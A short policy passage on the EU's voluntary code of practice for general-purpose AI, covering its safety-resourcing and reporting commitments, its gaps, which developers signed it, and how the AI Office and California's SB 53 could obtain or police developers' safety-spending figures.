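The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. It is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to provide appropriate staff, money and compute to the people responsible for managing severe risks. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. But the code sets no minimum share, and developers have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only when that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. When the code opened for signature in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of it.

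The AI Office can request further information from developers under the AI Act, so it could obtain staffing and compute figures without a new law. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. That would probably cover an invented safety budget, but it wouldn't stop a company from withholding the figure.
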